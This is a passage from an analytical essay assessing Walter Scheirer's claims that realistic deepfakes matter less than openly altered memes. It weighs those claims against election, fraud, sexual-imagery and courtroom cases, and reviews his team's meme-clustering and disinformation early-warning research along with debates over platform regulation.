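This example is weak because the word "altered" is so broad. Suppose a narrower detector looks only for realistic synthetic recordings of people and flags 10,000 items, of which 2,000 are harmful. Then 20% of the flagged items are harmful, and a team of reviewers could manage that number. An investigator who already suspects a particular recording does not need a detector to judge intent. Scheirer's point is a strong objection to scanning everything for signs of editing, but a much weaker one to testing a single disputed file.

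Scheirer told Beasley that an altered image was often dangerous only when people outside the community that made it misunderstood it. His favorite precedent is Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729), which suggested that the Irish poor sell their babies as food. Swift was attacking indifference to poverty, but some readers still take the pamphlet as a defense of cannibalism.

In *Internet Imagination Running Amok*, a review for The Bulwark, Dent (2024) responds to Scheirer with the example of the gunman who killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. The killer's manifesto was full of in-jokes and false leads. He was an insider who understood the humor perfectly and was performing for others who did too. The case weakens Scheirer's account of misunderstanding, though it fits his broader claim that harm depends on audience and use.

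Dent reports that Scheirer's book concedes there are rare occasions when people "take drastic action based on obviously false information," such as the militia plot to kidnap Governor Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan. Scheirer adds that federal investigators allegedly made matters worse by reinforcing the plotters' conspiracy theories. He told the University of Notre Dame that he found the spread of obviously fake content "more concerning" than the prospect of a perfect fake, because a funny meme can still carry a dangerous message.

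### Elections and wars since 2023

In December 2023 Scheirer told Nautilus that the arrival of deepfakes in 2017 had immediately raised fears that fake political videos would swing elections or set off violence. "But none of that has transpired," he said. The following year was a good test, since more than half the world's population lived in places holding major elections.

The 2024 elections mostly supported Scheirer's argument. The Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI changed the results in Britain, France, the European Union or the United States, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. The best-known American case was a robocall in January 2024 that used a clone of Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. It reached up to 20,000 voters, and the man who made the audio said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. No one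 has shown that it affected the result. The security specialist Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that two of the biggest falsehoods in the last weeks of the US presidential campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief, did not depend on AI.

But a lack of evidence for an effect is weaker than evidence of no effect. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* criticizes both the early alarm and the later relief because "too little data is available to draw concrete conclusions." A shift of a few tenths of a percentage point can decide a close race, and researchers would struggle to separate it from the effects of everything else in the campaign. Daepp and colleagues also note several exceptions in which fraudulent deepfakes were used and considered influential. Scheirer's "none" was too strong as a general statement, even if the predicted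 flood of election-deciding fakes did not arrive.

By 2026 the supply of fake videos had changed. KTTZ (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sora app ran for only six months, but that people used it to make false videos of bombs falling in the Middle East and of Venezuelans celebrating the US capture of Nicolás Maduro. Realistic clips of television hosts such as Jimmy Kimmel and Jon Stewart also spread in the summer of 2026. *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* (Veltman, 2026) describes these clips as easier to make than other deepfakes and potentially more disruptive. They fit Scheirer's categories badly, because viewers can mistake a fake monologue meant as a joke for something the satirist really said.

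Memes are still used in wartime propaganda. Munk studied the North Atlantic Fella Organization, a loose movement of volunteers who answer Russian propaganda about Ukraine with sarcastic memes. The Contrarian's *Why the Meme Wars are No Laughing Matter* quotes an Associated Press report that pro-Iran groups used AI in 2026 to mock Trump and to try to control the story of the war. These groups had realistic generators available and still chose ridicule, much as Scheirer would expect. None of the fakes described here is known to have changed the course of a war or an election, but people now have many more realistic fakes to sort through.

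### Fraud, sexual images and the courts

The argument works best for politics, where fakes are meant for a large audience. Scheirer does not discuss fraud or sexual deepfakes in his interviews with Beasley, IEEE Spectrum and Nautilus or in his own summary of the book, so those sources contain no reply to the cases that follow.

A fraudster needs to fool only a few people. If a caller with a cloned voice tries 10,000 people and fools one in a thousand, there are ten victims, and the other 9,990 people can't warn them. Kapoor and Narayanan set aside four financial scams in their collection for this reason, noting that more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing. Realism matters in these cases, but so does context, since a victim who hangs up and calls the impersonated relative's usual number may discover the fraud without any software.

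Non-consensual sexual imagery is harder for Scheirer's argument to account for, because it can do harm even if nobody believes it is real. The term "deepfake" comes from this kind of imagery. *Your Lying Eyes* (Immerwahr, 2023), the New Yorker essay on Scheirer's book, begins in December 2017, when the journalist Samantha Cole reported that a programmer calling himself "deepfakes" had put the actor Gal Gadot's face into a pornographic video. Habgood-Coote suggests that viewers could reason that they would have heard if Gadot had really made pornography. This reasoning protects viewers from a false belief, but it does not protect Gadot from the harm.

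In the 1920s and 1930s, the New York Evening Graphic published staged composite photographs, many of them sexualized pictures of women. The newspaper was not a reliable source of news, but Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* argues that its pictures still helped spread misogynist ideas. Scheirer is right that a detector cannot settle such a case, since it cannot determine whether the woman consented. But his reassurance that perfect fakes seldom persuade does not address this kind of harm.

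In court, the parties may dispute whether a recording is genuine, and a judge who has to decide that cannot look only at its message. The existence of deepfakes also helps people deny real evidence, an advantage legal scholars call the liar's dividend. RMIT University's *The Repost #07* (2025) reports that Tesla's lawyers tried to use it when they faced recordings of the company's chief executive making overblown claims. In a more recent example from The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), people dismissed genuine videos of Alex Pretti's confrontation with immigration officers as fake. The confrontation took place days before his fatal encounter with them in Minneapolis.

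Hany Farid and colleagues have some evidence of how far this doubt extends. They asked people to tell real videos from AI-generated ones, including some made with Sora. Average accuracy was about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, and people did worse on the real videos than on the fakes, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026).

This creates a difficulty for Scheirer's use of Arendt. He relies on genuine records to defeat false ones, which becomes harder as people dismiss genuine records more readily. He could fairly answer that constant warnings about deepfakes add to the same doubt, since the legal scholars themselves argue that liars gain credibility as the public learns more about fakes.

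Gavin Wilde, a former US National Security Council official, accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to recognize, but in *Pyrite or Panic?* (2025) he calls for better "institutional, rather than digital, backstops." This is close to Scheirer's position, although Scheirer puts the burden on the many people who know what happened rather than on institutions. Both approaches depend on trust, since, as Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* points out, proof of authenticity changes few minds if the audience distrusts whoever supplies it.

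## What Scheirer proposes instead

Scheirer has built software despite his doubts about detectors. In 2020 he and two Notre Dame colleagues, the computer scientist Tim Weninger and the peace studies researcher Michael Yankoski, described an AI early warning system in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It would look for "emerging malicious trends" in online images and alert people before an election went wrong or violence broke out. They argued, in a passage quoted by Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, that people post so much that only AI could follow such trends in real time. Scheirer's later proposals, most of them from interviews about his book, concern what people should expect from the internet and how they should behave on it, and need no software.

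### Sorting two million images

The team tried the system on Indonesia's presidential election of April 2019, which Joko Widodo won. His opponent, Prabowo Subianto, alleged fraud, and at least six people died in the unrest that followed. *Automatic Discovery of Meme Genres with Diverse Appearances* (Theisen, Brogan and colleagues, 2020), with Scheirer as senior author, describes the data and the method. The team gathered about 1.85 million images from Instagram and 174,000 from Twitter, covering the year to May 31, 2019. CekFakta, an Indonesian fact-checking organization, helped them choose which hashtags and accounts to follow.

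The software sorts images into meme genres, which are families of images that share an element, such as a hand gesture, a logo or a cartoon figure, even if everything else differs. The method was developed from provenance analysis and, like it, indexes images by their small distinctive patches. The software then takes a random tenth of the images and retrieves the 100 best matches for each. It links each matching pair, and the link is stronger when more patches correspond. Finally, it divides this network into groups whose members have strong direct or indirect links, so two images with nothing in common can end up in the same group if both resemble a third. It does not determine which image came first, which was the step where provenance analysis did worst.

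This produced 7,691 groups. Two million images were too many to check by hand, so the researchers showed paid workers four images from one group and one from another, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The workers chose correctly 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

A second test used 44,612 of the images and compared the method with two older ones that match whole pictures. Each method had to produce 100 groups. In the weighted column, each group's accuracy counts in proportion to its number of images.

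| Method | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy | Images in largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patches (Theisen and colleagues) | 62.4% | 57.3% | 7,093 |
| Whole image, neural network | 80.6% | 26.8% | 42,157 |
| Whole image, compact fingerprint | 38.3% | 21.8% | 42,565 |

The neural network had the best plain accuracy because it made many tiny groups of near-identical pictures and put almost everything else in one large group. The weighted figures are fairer, but the test favored the new method because the test images came from 100 groups that the same software had already formed and that students had judged to be related. On the Reddit "Photoshop battles" pictures, where the provenance software had also failed, weighted accuracy fell to 16%, and nearly half of the pictures ended up in a single group.

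A later version adds a short description of the whole image to each patch, so it can group different photographs of fighter jets as well as pictures that share a small logo. *Motif Mining* (Theisen, Gonzalez Cedre and colleagues, 2022) reports that the resulting groups match human expectations better than those of similar methods.

### What people still have to judge

Most of the workers who picked out the odd images knew little about Indonesian politics, so their answers show that the groups looked coherent but not what they were about. To find that out, undergraduates labeled the groups by hand. Advertisements made up 21.5% of the images, and many were for a dubious pill that promised to make adults taller. Nearly 10% showed voters holding up a finger dyed with the ink that Indonesians use to prevent double voting. The researchers had not expected so much celebration of democracy.

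A manipulation detector would have revealed little about those fingers. Theisen and colleagues write that forgery detection does not help with memes because most are openly altered. Their system looks for what people repeat, which suits Scheirer's interest in popular rather than perfect fakes. It also doesn't label images as false, so it avoids the false accusations that detectors produce.

But it leaves the hardest judgments to people. One group contained images with the false claim that a truck had run over a man, along with a fact-checker's image correcting it. The software grouped them because they looked alike. Another group held photographs of tally sheets that Subianto's supporters circulated as evidence of fraud. These may have been the most consequential images in the collection, and the researchers wrote that it was hard to tell whether anyone had altered them.

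The group's later study of the war in Ukraine gives a better idea of how much human work remains. For *An Avalanche of Images on Telegram Preceded Russia's Full-Scale Invasion of Ukraine*, Theisen, Yankoski and colleagues (2024) collected posts from 989 Russian military bloggers. The software sorted 144,048 images from the weeks around the invasion into 1,988 groups. Two experts who read Russian and Ukrainian examined 362 of the groups, chosen at random, and judged 33 politically important. An analyst would look through about eleven groups to find one that mattered, which is far easier than looking through thousands of single pictures.

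Even experts can be unsure what an altered image means. One showed Volodymyr Zelensky in front of a US Presidential Medal of Freedom, which he had not received. The researchers thought it might honor him as a defender of freedom or mock him as an American puppet.

### How early is the warning?

The Ukraine study reports that the bloggers' posts rose by 8,925% and their images by 5,352%. Writing about the research in *Memes and conflict*, Verdeja (2025) calls such changes "strong indicators of coming mass violence." He also describes the 5,352% as a rise in manipulated images, but the study's figure covers all images.

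These increases are weaker evidence of a warning than they appear. The researchers calculated both by comparing February 15, 2022, with February 24, the day the invasion began, when any war blogger would have had a lot to post about. More usefully, they found that posting began to climb unusually fast on February 4, nearly three weeks before the invasion. But they identified that date in hindsight, for a single war. To judge whether such surges can forecast a war, they would also have to count the surges that no war followed.

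The early warning system could also flag jokes. Ford, Yankoski and colleagues (2022) present a beta version of it in *MEWS*, a paper Scheirer did not co-author. They write that a new manipulation followed by rapid spread "suggests a disinformation campaign," but a successful meme fits the same pattern. If Scheirer is right that most altered images are parody, a system that relied on this pattern would mostly flag parody, and outsiders reading the alerts would be the most likely to miss the joke. Ford and colleagues do say that the software is "not intended to be a standalone solution," and they rely on local partners to interpret what it finds.

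Even a correct early warning could lead journalists to publicize something that would otherwise have stayed obscure. MIT Technology Review describes the hoax campaign #DraftMyWife, which major newspapers debunked fairly early. The corrections may have helped the hoaxers, who wanted to spread the meme as widely as possible.

The 2020 method connects memes that reuse pieces of the same picture, but a propagandist can now use an image generator to make a thousand different pictures with one message and no shared pieces. Matching whole images should catch some of these, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) warns that the volume of fabricated material may overwhelm any timely effort to sort real from fake.

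### Who does the watching

A system that follows what millions of people share is also a surveillance system. Ford and colleagues' version recognizes faces, reads the text in memes and links posts across platforms. Its intended users include newsrooms, civil society groups and government agencies. In the demonstration, face recognition identified Subianto, a presidential candidate, in a doctored photograph that put a hammer and sickle on another man's shirt. Exposing that smear is a reasonable use, but the same functions could help a government find out who is mocking it. Indonesia's government had blocked social media sites during the 2019 protests.

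The 2020 team collected only public posts, which it said were "meant to be shared," but people who post publicly have not necessarily agreed to let a government agency index their faces. The Kroc Institute reports that peace researchers would help recommend how to use and share the system's findings. That is sensible, but their recommendations would not bind a government that had its own copy. Scheirer himself has criticized one abuse of face analysis. In a paper listed on University of Notre Dame's *Walter Scheirer*, he and three co-authors attack software that claims to identify criminals from photographs of their faces, a practice described in the summary as "very dangerous."

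It is unclear whether anyone has relied on the Notre Dame system in an election. In the March 2020 press release, which Lab Manager's *An Early Warning System to Fight Disinformation Online* reprints, Scheirer said it was being evaluated for operational use, and two years later it was still in beta. According to Inkstick's *Can AI Help Combat Disinformation*, the International Foundation for Electoral Systems used its own system, along the same general lines, in Kenya's 2022 election and Nigeria's 2023 elections.

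### Altered images in scientific papers

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Scheirer began work on a similar system to look for manipulated images and inappropriate use of text in scientific papers. He told the University of Notre Dame that the flood of pandemic research included fabricated images and "straight-up scientific misconduct."

His objections to detectors are much weaker for figures in scientific papers. A figure is supposed to be evidence, so its author cannot explain an alteration as satire. Journals commonly allow authors to brighten a whole image but not to erase part of it or paste the same cells in twice, so software has something fairly definite to look for. The author is also known, so when software flags an image, an editor can ask for the original data before accusing anyone, in case it is a false alarm.

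Software cannot distinguish fraud from carelessness, since a researcher may insert the wrong file by mistake, and a search for copied images will not detect a figure that someone generated from scratch. Scheirer presented the software as only part of the answer. He blamed "perverse incentives" that reward scientists for the number of papers they publish, and wanted funders to set stricter rules for how researchers spend money and report findings. He also complained about pandemic projects that used AI to find signs of disease progression, calling this "technology no doctor asks for."

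### The internet as imagination

Scheirer's first remedy for the wider internet is to expect less of it. He told IEEE Spectrum that the 1990s phrase "information superhighway" had misled people. Companies that moved onto the network expected it to work "more or less like a database," with one set of facts that everybody could look up. Scheirer prefers the vision of the Canadian communication theorist Marshall McLuhan, who, he says, foresaw in the 1960s a global network on which people would exchange projections of their imagination. Scheirer thinks this is the internet we got. He told Beasley that huge platforms on which everyone talks at once "will never be a reliable source of facts."

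This is good advice for someone scrolling through memes, but it is less helpful when a bystander's video is the only record of what a police officer did. One interviewee told The American Prospect that without visual evidence neither the public nor the courts can judge what happened. People use the same platforms for storytelling and testimony, so lowering expectations of everything on them would also make genuine testimony easier to dismiss.

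Scheirer recommends older media for facts. They "tend to be more trustworthy sources of information when compared to social media," he told The Progressive in June 2024, according to the University of Notre Dame. But he also complained to IEEE Spectrum that major outlets present themselves as "the last firewall of democracy" despite a long record of publishing fakes. His examples include a "Dateline" story about a supposed government cover-up of alien life, and hackers who convinced the Los Angeles Times that they could move satellites. He also blames mainstream coverage for amplifying groups such as QAnon. These views are compatible because a newspaper can be careless and still be more reliable than social media, though readers who follow his advice will still encounter some hoaxes.

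Many younger people also don't share his ranking. Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 52% of American adults under 30 had at least some trust in information from social media, almost as many as trusted national news organizations (56%), while 71% trusted local ones. About 31% of adults under 30 turn to social media first for breaking news, compared with 6% of those over 65, according to Townhall's *New Pew Research Poll Shows Where Americans Get Their Breaking News* (2026).

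Scheirer also wants people to read for layers of meaning. He traces much online satire to the hackers of the 1980s and 1990s, who told stories that insiders found funny because outsiders would take them literally. "The out-group just hasn't figured it out," he said of people who mistake parody for misinformation. In practice, this means asking who made an image and for whom before treating it as a factual claim. This is hard when a picture carries no trace of its origin, and Scheirer offers no evidence that people can learn it. Some evidence supports the narrower approach of warning people about false rumors in advance. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* describes AI-written warning articles that reduced the damage false election rumors did to readers' confidence in elections.

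Scheirer asks people who make and share fakes, "Are you going to do it in a virtuous way?" He wants more people to make art and tell stories online, and thinks critics should ask whether the technology is at fault or "the people misusing the technology." His appeal to virtue may restrain someone about to forward a cruel joke, but probably not a swindler who has already decided to defraud people with a cloned voice.

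### The case for platform duties

These proposals put most of the burden on users. Beasley reports that Scheirer would rather have people rethink their expectations than see social media regulated ever more tightly, since forcing the internet to be "just the facts" is unrealistic. But he has also criticized big internet companies, telling Salon in November 2021 that they were avoiding a subject because "it threatens their core business."

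That criticism is a better argument for regulation than for personal virtue. If honesty threatens a company's profits, users' good behavior will not change its incentives. The Social Science Research Council's *Who Will Win the 2020 Meme War* argues that each new user brings data and advertising revenue, so platforms have reason to grow too large to moderate. Joan Donovan, who studies online manipulation, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a small, well-connected group can distort public understanding by using the products as designed. She partly blamed lax consumer regulation for how the companies grew.

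Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, answered The Progressive's question about disinformation in the same week as Scheirer. In *One Question*, Schroeder (2024) agrees that people should check what they share but gives platforms and AI developers "a much greater responsibility," because deepfakes can be too convincing for individuals to detect. She wants developers to block AI-generated content featuring candidates during elections. That rule would also block a good deal of satire, and it would have blocked the candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice.

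Scheirer's doubts apply most strongly to rules like this one, which require someone to decide what people may say. Dickinson (2022), in *Big Tech's Tightening Grip on Internet Speech*, points out that Americans cannot agree on what speech to permit and that a few companies already decide for the whole country. Making platforms liable for every false post would probably worsen the problem, because a company facing lawsuits would find it safer to delete a doubtful joke than to defend it.

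Other duties don't require a platform to judge truth or humor. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove a non-consensual sexual image, real or synthetic, after a valid request from the person shown. The main question is whether that person consented. Lawmakers could also require platforms to give outside researchers access to their data. This would have helped Scheirer's team, which had to gather its two million Indonesian images with a browser plugin and a downloading script.
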